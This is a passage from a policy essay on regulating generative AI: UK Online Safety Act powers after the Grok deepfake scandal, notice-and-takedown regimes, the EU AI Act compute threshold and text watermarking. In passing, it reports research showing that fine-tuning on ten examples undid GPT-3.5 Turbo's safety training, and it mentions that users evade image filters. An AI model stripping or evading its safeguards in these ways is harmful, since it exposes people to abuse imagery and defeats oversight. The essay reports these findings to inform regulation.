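The amendment gave a minister the power to impose those duties later through regulations, which Parliament can approve or reject but rarely rewrites. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) describes the OSA's "uneven application" to generative AI. The regulations could address illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences. Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* notes that ministers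 would be able to amend any provision of the OSA to address illegal AI-generated content.

That breadth partly meets Rei-Anderson's objection, because ministers can write new duties as well as extend old ones. It also means that Parliament passed the power without knowing what the duties would be. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who campaigns for children's safety online, objected to this on March 18, saying that the "very broad power is not matched by substance" (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026).

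Kidron wanted Parliament to write the rule itself, as a criminal offence. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) describes her amendments, which the Lords approved that day. Companies would have had to assess and address a chatbot's risks before making it available in the UK. Supplying a chatbot that produced certain content would have been a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison. For adult users, the offence covered content that promotes terrorism, violence or threats to national security or public safety. For users under 18, it also covered content that the OSA treats as harmful to children, including pornography and encouragement of suicide or eating disorders.

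On that description, the offence might not have covered an adult who used a chatbot to make a fake intimate picture of another adult, which was a large part of the Grok scandal. The House of Commons Library summarizes the amendments more broadly, as offences of creating or providing a chatbot that can make illegal content. Taken literally, that would be very wide, since a determined user can probably get illegal content out of almost any chatbot. Kidron's approach had the advantage of applying to the supply of the product, so a company could not avoid it by removing a sharing button. Its drawback was that criminal law is a severe way to regulate software whose makers cannot predict every answer. A regulator can instead ask for better safeguards first and fine the company if it refuses.

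Ministers preferred to work through Ofcom. On April 14, Sarah Jones, a minister, told the Commons that the new power would require chatbots such as Grok to "proactively remove" illegal intimate images from their services, according to Hansard. That wording suits a social network that hosts posts better than a standalone generator, which mostly needs to avoid making such images.

The government offered Kidron a report by the end of the year on what it had done, instead of the offence she had proposed. On April 16 she replied that she had "been met with process, not action". According to Hansard, Lord Hanson answered that the government shared her aim of protecting children from chatbots. The bill became law on April 29, and Osborne Clarke's summary of the Act lists the power but no general offence of supplying an unsafe chatbot.

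The Act defines AI services as internet services that can produce AI-generated content, "whether in whole or in part". This covers image generators and AI features inside larger products. It doesn't cover a model file that people run on their own computers, but two new offences may. The Act makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a generator of child sexual abuse images or a generator of fake intimate images, and the second category can include "information in electronic form". Parliament aimed these offences at "nudification" tools and at models that someone has adapted to produce abuse material. It is less certain how they apply to a general-purpose model that can produce such images. The Act also requires social networks and search services to deal with reported intimate images within 48 hours.

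### What had changed by December 2026

Ofcom's investigation of X was still open in the autumn, nine months after it began, and the regulator had not issued even a provisional decision against the company. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator decided in October to concentrate on X's duties on illegal content. It had discovered that accounts without a verified age could sometimes see pornography on X that should have been behind an age check, a fault not directly related to the reports about Grok. X corrected this, and Ofcom set aside the child-safety part of the case without making a finding. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

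Some of the delay arose because Ofcom had to establish the facts. Its chair, Ian Cheshire, told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) session on October 20 that the regulator had not known what Grok did with nudification until it investigated. He also thought X had changed its behavior, and he was prepared to ask for more powers where Ofcom reached the limits of the OSA. Formal findings are therefore an incomplete measure of what the Act achieved. Ofcom could put pressure on X from the first week because X was clearly a regulated service, but it had much less power over xAI.

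Ministers took the first formal step toward using their new power on December 8, when they opened a seven-week consultation. The culture department (DCMS), now responsible for online safety, announced it in *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that ministers asked only how to close the gap. They proposed a new category of AI services that Ofcom would supervise. The consultation covers image, video and audio generators, and tools that act on a user's behalf.

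The proposals would require providers to assess how likely their service is to generate illegal material and to reduce that likelihood. This duty applies to creating content rather than spreading it. The government still describes the problem as a gap, but its remedy is closer to Rei-Anderson's diagnosis than to Starmer's promise to apply the existing duties to everyone. The consultation closes on January 26, 2027, and DCMS plans to lay regulations before Parliament later that year. Until then, a standalone image generator without search or sharing remains outside the Act's main duties.

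The power also covers only illegal content. As Rei-Anderson notes, a chatbot can harm someone without producing anything illegal, for example by encouraging a lonely teenager to depend on it. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that children use chatbots more widely than adults do and that both turn to them for companionship. Kidron's offence would have covered some legal but harmful content for under-18s. Instead, another act passed in April gives the government powers to restrict children's access to online services or to particular features. *UK under-16s social media rules to reach into gaming and AI chatbots* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in June that ministers were expected to include chatbots in those restrictions.

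### The European investigation

On January 26, the European Commission opened its own investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its network. The Commission had clear authority over X because X is a very large online platform under the DSA. In April, Bassini and Palumbo wrote in Verfassungsblog that the Commission might be able to act against X but not necessarily against Grok. They thought it would be paradoxical to apply the DSA's tools to generators inside platforms and exclude others only because they stand alone.

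The EU and UK laws leave different gaps. The OSA applies to small services as well as large ones, but its main duties concern content that users share or find through search. The DSA's risk duties extend to the design of a whole service but apply only to very large services. ChatGPT's designation showed that these can include a standalone chatbot that searches the web. If standalone Grok became large enough, the Commission could argue that its image tool was a system related to the search engine. Ofcom would find that harder to argue, because the British duties for search services concern search content. A small generator that never searches the web and has no public gallery would escape the platform duties in both places.

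Data protection law offers another way to regulate Grok. On the day Ofcom explained the limits of its powers, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, opened an investigation into both X and xAI. It covers Grok's development and use, including whether the companies had safeguards against harmful images made with people's personal data. A photograph of an identifiable person is personal data, so the law applies even if no other user sees what the software does with it. Rei-Anderson treats the investigation as a reason for the government not to rush into extending the OSA. That argument is good when applied to deepfakes of real people, but weaker for abuse images of invented children or a chatbot that encourages suicide, where misuse of personal data may have little to do with the harm.

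### Adding rules to a complicated Act

Lauro Fava, a technology lawyer, objects to the remedy for a different reason. In Pinsent Masons' *'Tailored rules' for AI chatbots 'would add to Online Safety Act complexity'*, he argues that the Act's rules suit social media and search, so chatbots would probably need their own. These would complicate a law that he already considers too prescriptive and that, by the government's estimate, covers at least 100,000 services. Fava would prefer laws that set objectives and let companies decide how to meet them. He expects such laws to be quicker to pass and less likely to become outdated as the technology changes.

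The Act's history supports his concern about delay. In *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, Smith (2026) observes that three years after it became law, its supporters find Ofcom too cautious, while its critics complain of unclear scope and the removal of too much content. Ofcom had to write and consult on dozens of statutory documents, which Smith thinks was always likely to take years. In *The Online Safety Act*, Woodhouse (2026) does not expect the original Act to be fully in force until mid-2027. The regulations on AI services are due in Parliament the same year, and Ofcom may then need more time to explain what they require.

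Smith's account also casts doubt on Fava's alternative. Smith thinks a regulator with flexible powers needs the procedures that slow Ofcom down, because they protect companies and users from misuse of those powers. A short law requiring chatbot companies to prevent illegal content would still leave Ofcom to decide how much prevention was enough. Ofcom would have to consult on that too, and companies would want detailed guidance before they spent money on safeguards.

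Rei-Anderson's warnings about excessive enforcement are more specific, and ministers can address them in the regulations. One is that companies might monitor private conversations to find illegal content. Another is that a site such as Hugging Face, where developers share models, might have to examine each model for the illegal material it could produce. The regulations could rely on testing and automatic filters instead of staff reading people's chats, and could treat a company that runs a generator differently from a site that distributes models. These distinctions would make the rules longer, but without them the burden could fall on services that have little control over the harm.

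A separate category might also make the law simpler for some companies. The developer of a standalone generator must now work out whether users can share its pictures, whether it performs a search and whether its output is pornographic. For illegal content, the developer could instead need to ask only whether the service generates material for the public. Companies such as X would gain less, because a social network with a built-in generator would belong to two categories. Ministers would have to decide which duties apply when Grok makes a picture and a user posts it.

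## Removal duties when content is generated on request

A social network can delete a post containing a fake intimate picture, but the generator that made the picture can produce a similar one for the next person who asks. Lawmakers wrote removal duties for content already published, so those duties do much less about output that a service creates privately and can create again.

### From report to appeal

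The DSA has one of the most detailed notice-and-action procedures. Article 16 lets people report content electronically in a notice that should explain why the content is illegal and give its "exact electronic location", usually a web address. The reporter normally adds a name, an email address and a statement of good faith. The host then assesses the content and tells the reporter its decision. The DSA sets no fixed deadline, but the decision must be timely, careful and objective. Online platforms must give priority to notices from trusted flaggers, which are organizations that national regulators recognize as skilled at finding illegal content.

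A host that removes something must give reasons to the person who posted it, including the law or the term of service it relied on and whether it used automation. On all but the smallest online platforms, that person has six months to complain, and the platform can't use software alone to decide the complaint. Someone who reported content can also contest a refusal to remove it. Either person can then go to an independent dispute body, whose decisions are not binding, or to court. Platforms must also suspend people who often send clearly unfounded reports.

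Each step of a removal duty depends on a stored copy of the content. The assessor must be able to view that copy, deleting it must solve the problem, and an appeal requires an author who objects and a copy to restore.

AI-generated content meets these conditions once a user posts it. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined the policies of 40 popular social media platforms in spring 2025. Just over two-thirds of the platforms explicitly addressed AI-generated content, mostly by applying their existing content rules to it, and the rest relied on their general policies. A public gallery or a shared conversation on a chatbot's own site also has an address, so the company can take it down in the usual way.

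### When a deleted answer comes back

The company may keep a copy of a private answer in the user's account, but deleting it doesn't stop the model from repeating the content, because the model composes each answer afresh, usually in different words. To prevent a repeat, the company has to filter requests or answers, train the model to refuse, or change what the model has learned. Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, proposed something of this kind for libel in 2023. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) cites his proposal as "notice-and-blocking".

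Blocking also disrupts the later steps of the procedure, because nobody posted the answer and so there is no author to receive reasons or appeal. People who ask the question later won't know that a filter has changed the answer. When a platform wrongly deletes a post, its author may complain, but an overbroad filter on a chatbot can go unnoticed for years.

### A false claim in different words

Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a patient that Ruth Keller, a dentist, lost her license for insurance fraud. It tells another patient that regulators struck her off for billing work she hadn't done, and tells a third to be careful "given her past problems with insurers". Keller sends the company a notice with one of these conversations and a certificate from the licensing authority. The company could respond in several ways.

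| Response | What it would stop | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the reported conversation | That copy | The next patient gets a new answer |
| Block the exact sentence | Word-for-word repeats | Paraphrases and translations get through |
| Block her name | Almost every version | Her opening hours disappear, and so do other Ruth Kellers |
| Check draft answers about her for the claim | Many paraphrases | The checker misses hints or blocks true statements |
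| Change the model itself | Possibly the claim at its source | The change may not carry over to related questions |

OpenAI has tried blocking names. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names, including those of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor it had falsely described as a convicted briber, and Jonathan Turley, a law professor about whom it had invented a harassment allegation. Earlier that year, the privacy group noyb had complained on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could block information about the person but could not block only the birthday.

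Changing the model instead is not simple. In 2023, Cohen and colleagues tested methods for editing individual facts in language models and found that the edits often failed to carry over to facts that followed from them. After such an edit, a model might no longer generate the claim that Keller lost her license but still generate advice that patients find a licensed dentist instead.

A reasonable notice rule would therefore require the company to block answers that state or imply, in any wording or language, that this particular dentist lost her license for fraud. It would still allow answers that mention the rumor in order to deny it. If the chatbot had taken the claim from a web page, the company could also exclude that page from its searches, and Keller could send an ordinary notice to the site that hosts it. The block should also have a review date, because Keller could actually lose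 her license one day.

To check compliance, an inspector would have to ask the chatbot about Keller many times, in fresh conversations and with varied wording, because there is no web page whose removal can be confirmed. If 300 independent tests produce no repeat, the inspector can be 95 percent confident that the true rate for questions of that kind is below about 1 percent. Showing a rate below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 tests without a repeat. Even then, the result applies only to questions like those tested, and it may no longer hold after the next model update.

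The inspector would also need a separate set of questions to measure over-removal. These could ask for Keller's address, or about another dentist with the same name, or about dentists who actually lost their licenses. A company that blocked the chatbot from answering all of these would pass the first test but fail the second. Without the second test, the easiest way to comply would be to block her name.

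### What removal duties have done so far

The largest body of evidence on takedown notices comes from copyright. Since 1998, the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act has protected hosts and search engines from copyright claims over users' material if they remove it promptly after a valid notice. For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen online services and senders of notices. They also had trained reviewers check random samples from more than 108 million removal requests sent over six months, most to Google's web search.

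All the requests in the main sample appeared to come from automated systems, and nearly 30 percent were of questionable validity. In one request in 25, the material didn't match the copyrighted work at all, which would mean about 4.5 million such errors in the full set. One notice in 14 raised a question of fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. In a second sample, from Google's image search, 70 percent of requests raised serious doubts. One person had sent more than half of the requests in that sample, and probably all of them were invalid. If they were, roughly 36 percent of the remaining requests were doubtful.

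The study measured errors in requests, which don't necessarily lead to wrongful removals, since a service can reject a bad request. Google helped fund the study, though Urban and colleagues report that neither funder influenced the methods or results. A critique on a University of Akron blog says the research is narrow and overstates its findings. The criticism of narrowness is fair for the numbers, since most came from a single search engine. The finding about appeals has wider support, because services said in interviews that the counter-notice procedure was impractical, and the samples showed no use of it.

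Karaganis told TorrentFreak, in *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”*, that people make more mistakes than software on average, but that automation produces too many notices for anyone to review properly. The volume has grown much larger since then. Van der Sar, in *Google's Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows*, puts the total number of reported links at more than 21 billion and adds that most links from the top sender in November 2026 weren't in Google's index. Services don't obey every notice, though. Van der Sar reports in *Reddit's Copyright Removals Rise as Repeat Infringer Bans Drop* that Reddit removed 55 percent of the 465,803 items that copyright owners reported in the first half of 2026.

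Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) was a more direct test of the effect of deadlines, from 2018 until the DSA largely replaced it in 2024. Large social networks had 24 hours to remove manifestly unlawful posts and usually a week to remove other unlawful ones. Systematic failures could bring fines of up to €50 million. Critics expected the networks to delete almost anything that people reported. Echikson and Knodt, of the Centre for European Policy Studies, compared the companies' reports for the first six months. Twitter acted on about 11 percent of 264,818 complaints and YouTube on 27 percent of 214,827. Facebook acted on 21 percent, but counted only 1,704 complaints. The authorities later fined it €2 million for incomplete reporting, partly because its complaint form was hard to find.

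Those rates make indiscriminate deletion seem unlikely, and the German government's 2020 evaluation found no clear evidence of over-removal. But the networks checked posts against their own rules before checking them against German law, so they could remove a lawful post under those rules without anyone recording a legal mistake. The Future of Free Speech, an American think tank, collected comments from large German Facebook pages and YouTube channels in 2023 and had lawyers assess those that later disappeared. The lawyers judged more than 98 percent of them legal, but the researchers could not tell whether the platform, the page's owner or the commenter had deleted them.

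NetzDG may also have had benefits that removal figures don't measure. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz found that posts became less hateful after the law took effect, and that crimes against refugees fell most where people used far-right social media heavily. The difference was about 1 percent for each standard deviation increase in such use.

The DSA's public database of moderation decisions, open since September 2023, offers far more data but can't settle the argument because it doesn't contain the posts themselves. Outsiders can count removals but can't check whether they were right. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci analyzed all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. The platforms differed greatly in how they moderated, and many records, especially X's, were inconsistent with each other or with the companies' own reports.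 Kaushal and colleagues, who studied 131 million records from November 2023, found that platforms usually cited their own terms of service rather than the law.

Researchers have paid less attention to services that ignore valid notices than to over-removal. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021), which keeps a list of over-removal studies, notes the need for evidence on this problem. Qiwei and colleagues tested X's response in 2024 by posting 50 AI-generated nude pictures and reporting half as copyright infringements and half as non-consensual nudity. X removed every picture in the copyright group within 25 hours and none in the other group during the three-week test. Federal law backed the copyright notices, while the nudity reports relied only on X's own policy. The experiment was small and covered one platform, so it can't show how others behaved.

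### How much speed is worth

Delay does the most damage when people are copying an image from one site to another, but a short deadline leaves less time to consider whether a report is right. In 2020, France's Constitutional Council struck down a law that gave platforms 24 hours to remove manifestly illegal hate speech. It objected that platforms would have had to judge posts without a court and under threat of heavy fines, which would have given them reason to delete lawful posts too.

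For generated answers, legislators could set separate deadlines for a temporary block and a lasting one. A chatbot company would have two days after a credible notice to block a claim broadly, then a few weeks to replace that block with a narrower one and test it. This would give Keller quick relief without leaving her name unusable. The second deadline would need to be binding, since the company would otherwise have little reason to narrow the block.

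### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Legislators have set their firmest removal deadlines for AI-generated intimate images. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) examines 409 laws and policies on harmful online information and finds a shift from general bans on falsehood toward rules on specific harms, such as deepfakes and intimate imagery, with platforms taking on more of the responsibility.

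The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including "digital forgeries" made with AI. Since May 19, 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) lists four requirements for a request: a signature from the person depicted or a representative, enough information to find the image, a brief good-faith statement that the image is non-consensual, and contact details. The FTC (2026), which enforces these duties, warned of civil penalties of $53,088 per violation.

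The platform must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. Companies usually find copies by hashing, which turns a file into a digital fingerprint. A perceptual hash can still match after someone crops or resizes the picture. Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act* reports that the FTC also encourages platforms to share hashes with services that help victims. But a newly generated picture of the same person is not a copy, and its hash may not resemble the old one. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University, writing in Techdirt's *Hey Platforms*, notes that AI can produce different images so quickly that victims may struggle to request removals fast enough.

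Pfefferkorn worries mainly that platforms will remove too much. The Act doesn't require platforms to offer an appeal, sets no penalty for requests made in bad faith and protects platforms that remove lawful material. She fears that people will use the Act against sex workers, transgender people and political critics. A reviewer often can't tell from a picture whether the person in it consented, so even a platform acting in good faith will make mistakes. Pfefferkorn accepts that a report from the victim may be the only way for a platform to find out that they didn't consent. Experience with copyright suggests that an appeal procedure would help only if people found it easy to use.

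Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act has so far consisted mainly of criminal cases and warnings. *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026), published by NCOSE, a campaign group that lobbied for the Act, describes the first conviction, in April 2026. James Strahler, who admitted publishing digital forgeries, had more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based models on his phone. A removal notice to any one of them would have done little to slow him. The Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security also seized two websites that distributed deepfake pornography.

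Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, checked 16 apps and platforms in the week before the deadline and found a reporting route on all but Apple's App Store. Some routes were hard to find, and Bluesky accepted reports only from people with an account. In September, the FTC was still telling victims how to report platforms that missed the deadline (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). The Act doesn't require platforms to publish how many requests they receive or reject. Pfefferkorn wants platforms to include these figures in their transparency reports because outsiders can't measure delay or abuse without them.

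The Act reaches some generators too. On May 20 the FTC (2026) warned "nudifying" services, which digitally undress people in photographs, that they appeared to be covered platforms and had no removal process. The definition includes online services that regularly "publish, curate, host, or make available" such images. A site with a gallery of users' results easily fits, but it is less certain that a service showing each picture only to the customer who ordered it does. Even if that service is covered, the victim may never learn that the picture exists, and so may never ask for its removal.

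Congress may extend the approach to other deepfakes. Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel* reports that a bill to set up a system for reporting AI deepfakes for removal passed the Senate Judiciary Committee in June 2026, although some senators wanted to resolve free-speech concerns before a full vote.

### The UK's 48-hour duty

The UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 sets the same deadline. A user-to-user service must take down a reported intimate image, and a search service must stop people from finding it through search. MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) adds that companies must prevent people from uploading the image again.

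The British version gives public authorities a larger role. As Osborne Clarke explains, ministers can name trusted flaggers to help services decide what counts as an intimate image. They can also set up a register of such images, require services to block everything on it and charge those services fees. A service that doesn't comply with a formal Ofcom order to remove an image commits a crime. Trusted flaggers could reduce the problem of bad-faith reports, which the American Act leaves to the platforms, but the duty is too recent to show whether they will.

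A register has the same weakness as hashing when the service makes new pictures. To refuse every future fake of one victim, a generator would have to recognize her face, so someone would have to store biometric data about people whose privacy had already been invaded. It would be simpler for the generator to refuse sexual images of any real person unless it could confirm consent. This rule wouldn't depend on a notice, so it would also protect people who don't yet know they have been targeted. The law would still need the 48-hour duty for pictures made with other tools.

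### Extending notices to generative models

In 2023, Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer proposed applying the DSA's core moderation rules, including those on notice and action and trusted flaggers, to large generative models. They also proposed transparency and risk-management duties, and wanted most regulation to address concrete high-risk uses rather than the pretrained model. Their proposal is attractive because a company could correct a fault at its source, before users post the results on dozens of platforms.

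*Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* predicts a "transplant rejection" if legislators extend notice and takedown from copyright to generative AI. It argues that copyright notices work because they rest on detailed facts that a service can verify, while complaints about a chatbot's answers often don't. Urban and colleagues found many copyright notices doubtful, so the contrast is weaker than it looks. But their finding strengthens the objection, because complaints about reputation or political bias would probably be even harder to assess.

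The paper also argues that competing sources can correct much of what chatbots get wrong. That may be true of a false claim about a president, but it is less likely to help Ruth Keller, because a patient may find almost nothing else about her online.

Legislators could answer most of the objection by limiting binding notices to complaints that a company can check, such as those based on an official register, a court's finding of defamation, or an intimate image of the complainant. Other reports would still be useful evidence of faults. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) expects companies to combine automated detection with human feedback, especially from trusted flaggers. Flaggers would be valuable here because each user sees only one answer, while an organization can ask the same question hundreds of times to see whether the error recurs.

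A notice also has to reach someone who can act on it. The company that runs a chatbot can add a filter within hours, but it may have licensed the model from another developer, and chatbots run by that developer's other customers will keep giving the false answer. The rule could require the company to pass a confirmed notice to the developer, and the developer to warn its customers or correct the next version. That wouldn't change copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

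## Rules written only for AI

Safeguards in a downloadable model have to be in place before release, but platform law rarely applies that early because it covers services that have users. An AI-specific law can put duties on a developer while the model is still in training. It can also require image generators to mark pictures as they make them, and set rules for a user's private conversations with a chatbot. But legislators must define the technology to do this, and their definitions have caused much of the trouble with these laws.

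### How the AI Act came to cover models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft regulated AI systems by the use their developers intended. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set heavy requirements for sensitive ones, such as screening job applicants. For chatbots and deepfakes, it required only a disclosure that they were artificial, and it added no requirements for most other systems. This approach suited a program that sorts job applications, because the company selling it knows what it is for.

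ChatGPT could sort job applications too, but it could also explain a diagnosis or write a bedtime story. OpenAI also sold access to the underlying model, and other companies built products on it. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025), a paper for the think tank CERRE, explains that legislators could have kept the original design and held the company behind each product responsible, whoever had made the model. Those companies objected that they could not answer for faults in someone else's model. Model developers replied that the risks became real only when somebody built a product. Legislators did not want a law that let each side blame the other, and some believed that certain risks came from the models themselves, however they were used.

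According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Parliament and the Council added a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. France, Germany and Italy resisted in November 2023, arguing that the Act should regulate applications of AI, not the technology itself. France and Germany also had an industrial interest in this principle because they had start-ups building such models. Under the compromise reached that December, developers of general-purpose models must document them, summarize their training data and have a copyright policy. Developers whose models pose a "systemic risk", the Act's term for a risk from the most capable models, must also test them and reduce the dangers.

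The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate a model before release, restrict access to it and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

### The compute threshold

Article 51 of the Act, in the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, classifies general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities" as having systemic risk. Regulators can establish these capabilities with benchmarks and other technical tools, and the Commission can designate a model after a warning from a scientific panel. The Act also presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication). The developer of such a model must notify the Commission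 and can try to rebut the presumption, but rebuttals are meant to succeed only in exceptional cases.

Engineers usually estimate the total with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the words or parts of words in its training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it.

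| Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate operations | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 70 billion | 24 trillion | 1.01 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

The first and last rows are close to two models that Meta released in 2024. The middle row is a network the same size as the first but trained for longer.

Legislators had practical reasons to count operations. Researchers had found that language models improve fairly predictably as developers use more computing power in training. A developer can calculate the number of operations before training starts, before the model has users or has caused harm, and outsiders can check the figure. Testing for dangerous abilities is harder at that stage, and agreeing on what the results mean is even more difficult.

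But training compute can be a poor measure of what a model can do. In distillation, a large model helps to train a smaller one, which may then perform nearly as well on many tasks. Meyers and colleagues point out that the small model can pose the same risks as the large one while staying below the threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, a distilled version counts as part of the original model if the original developer made it, but not if another company did. Two nearly identical small models could therefore have different legal status. A 2025 New York bill on frontier models, the most advanced ones, also covered models distilled from them if the computing cost more than $5 million.

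Fine-tuning causes a similar difficulty. The guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the developer of a new one if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the first row, that is about five trillion more tokens of training. Removing safeguards can take far less compute. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for under 20 cents.

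Some serious harms also come from models far below the threshold for systemic risk. Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion as a downloadable file in 2022, after about 150,000 hours of training on Nvidia A100 chips. If the chips ran at a third of their top speed, the training took about 6 × 10²² operations. That is less than 1 percent of that threshold, and also below the 10²³ operations that the Commission uses as one sign that a model is general-purpose. People have since adapted Stable Diffusion to make fake nude pictures and images of child abuse.

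The Commission can change the threshold without a new act of parliament. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that it had not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The figure dated from 2023, and he expected tens of models to pass it within months. A threshold meant for the most advanced models would then cover many that were no longer exceptional, while small models with dangerous uses remained below it. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶, the figure in New York's bill, would exempt the 400-billion-parameter model in the table, but Stable Diffusion would still fall below the threshold.

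Meyers and colleagues suggest the number of users as a simpler, technology-neutral measure that is harder to manipulate. It works for a large service, as the DSA shows, but a model has no users before its release, and nobody can reliably count the people who run a downloaded copy. Meyers and colleagues also expect the compute threshold to matter less as the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, gains experience in judging capabilities directly. On that view, the threshold was a way to start enforcement without long arguments about which models to include.

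### Did the late change improve the Act?

Ojanen thinks the AI Act would have been badly out of date when it took effect without the chapter on models, because a law about intended uses would hardly have covered software that had none. Ojanen accepts that the compute threshold departs from technology neutrality, but considers it more important whether a specific rule widens or narrows a law's reach as the technology changes, and thinks this one widened it.

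Wang and colleagues doubt that a model is the right thing to regulate. Hiring and lending programs raise many of the same concerns, such as discrimination and the right to an explanation, so one law can sensibly cover both. General-purpose models have no such shared set of concerns. The same model can help a lawyer draft a contract, where the danger is an invented precedent or a leaked secret, and help a programmer write code, where the danger is a security flaw. A rule for the model has to ignore these differences and deal mostly with technical properties such as size. Wang and colleagues call such regulation "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

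Testing the model doesn't fully solve this problem. Evaluators can compare a hiring program's predictions with known outcomes, but a general-purpose model has no single task to test, so they measure broad abilities with questions that may not resemble the tasks it is later used for. A hospital that fine-tunes the model and connects it to patient records can get results that the developer's tests did not predict. Wang and colleagues therefore want most rules to depend on how a model is used and the consequences of that use.

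These views conflict less than they seem to because they rest on different measures of success. Ojanen asks whether the law still covers the technology, while Wang and colleagues ask whether its duties match the harm. The AI Act can cover the technology well and still impose duties that fit the harm poorly. Wang and colleagues also accept technical criteria as a last resort, when a neutral rule would be impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and due to the technology, and the benefits exceed the costs.

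Help with making biological weapons could meet those conditions, because punishment after a pandemic would come far too late. Even in that case, they advise legislators to look at every step from idea to attack. An attacker still needs biological materials, equipment and practical skill, and controls on those may be more reliable than a rule about the model. If AI makes one step easier, regulators should check which existing controls depended on that step being hard.

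Because people can make fake intimate pictures instantly, cheaply and in large numbers, Wang and colleagues also suggest requiring image generators to block such pictures of real people. They concede that users have often evaded existing filters. But such a rule would target a specific harm from a specific technology, and it needs no compute threshold, so it could apply to a generator as small as Stable Diffusion. The chapter on general-purpose models would address that harm much less directly.

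Meyers and colleagues object instead that the Act is written for a single arrangement, in which one company develops a model, a second builds a system around it and a third uses that system. Real products may combine several models, some derived from others. Many companies also get their models from online catalogues, and Microsoft's listed more than 1,700 when the paper appeared. Yet the Act's rules for distributors concern finished systems and hardly mention businesses that distribute models.

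A developer whose model poses systemic risk must report a serious incident to the authorities, but has no specific duty to warn other companies that built products on the same model. A developer whose model falls below the systemic-risk threshold has no duty under the Act to report incidents, even if someone has died. Meyers and colleagues propose that the law could name one company as mainly responsible before release, to avoid duplicated work, and then require everyone in the chain to share what others need to fix a problem. Amazon and Microsoft, which both run model catalogues, were among the CERRE members that gave the project support or input, but the proposal could give such businesses more duties.

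The EU's old telecoms rules had a similar weakness. The AI Act's definition of an AI system does not name a technique and may well last, but the Act's assumption about which parties do what may become outdated.

### Labels for generated content

Some AI-specific rules are much narrower. The AI Act requires chatbots to tell people they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious, and generators to put a machine-readable mark in their output. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. Clancy (2026) notes in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks still had to tell customers about chatbots from August, although legislators had postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

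Platform law can't easily produce information about a picture's origin. The DSA lists marking deepfakes among the measures that very large platforms can take against systemic risks to society, but a platform often can't tell where a picture came from. The generator can record that when it makes the picture. California's AI Transparency Act requires generators with more than a million monthly users to embed hidden information in pictures, video and sound, and from 2027 it requires large platforms to look for such information and show it to their users.

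Hidden information attached to a file usually disappears when someone takes a screenshot. A watermark in the content itself lasts longer. In 2023, John Kirchenbauer and colleagues described one for text. Before the model chooses each token, the software uses the previous token to split the vocabulary at random into a "green" half and a "red" half, then makes green tokens more likely. Readers don't notice, but a detector that knows the method can repeat the splits and count the green tokens. Unmarked writing should be about half green. The chance that it would have at least 130 green tokens out of 200 is less than one in 50,000, but the chance of at least 13 out of 20, the same proportion, is about 13 percent. The method is therefore much better at identifying an essay than a short post, and paraphrasing weakens it.

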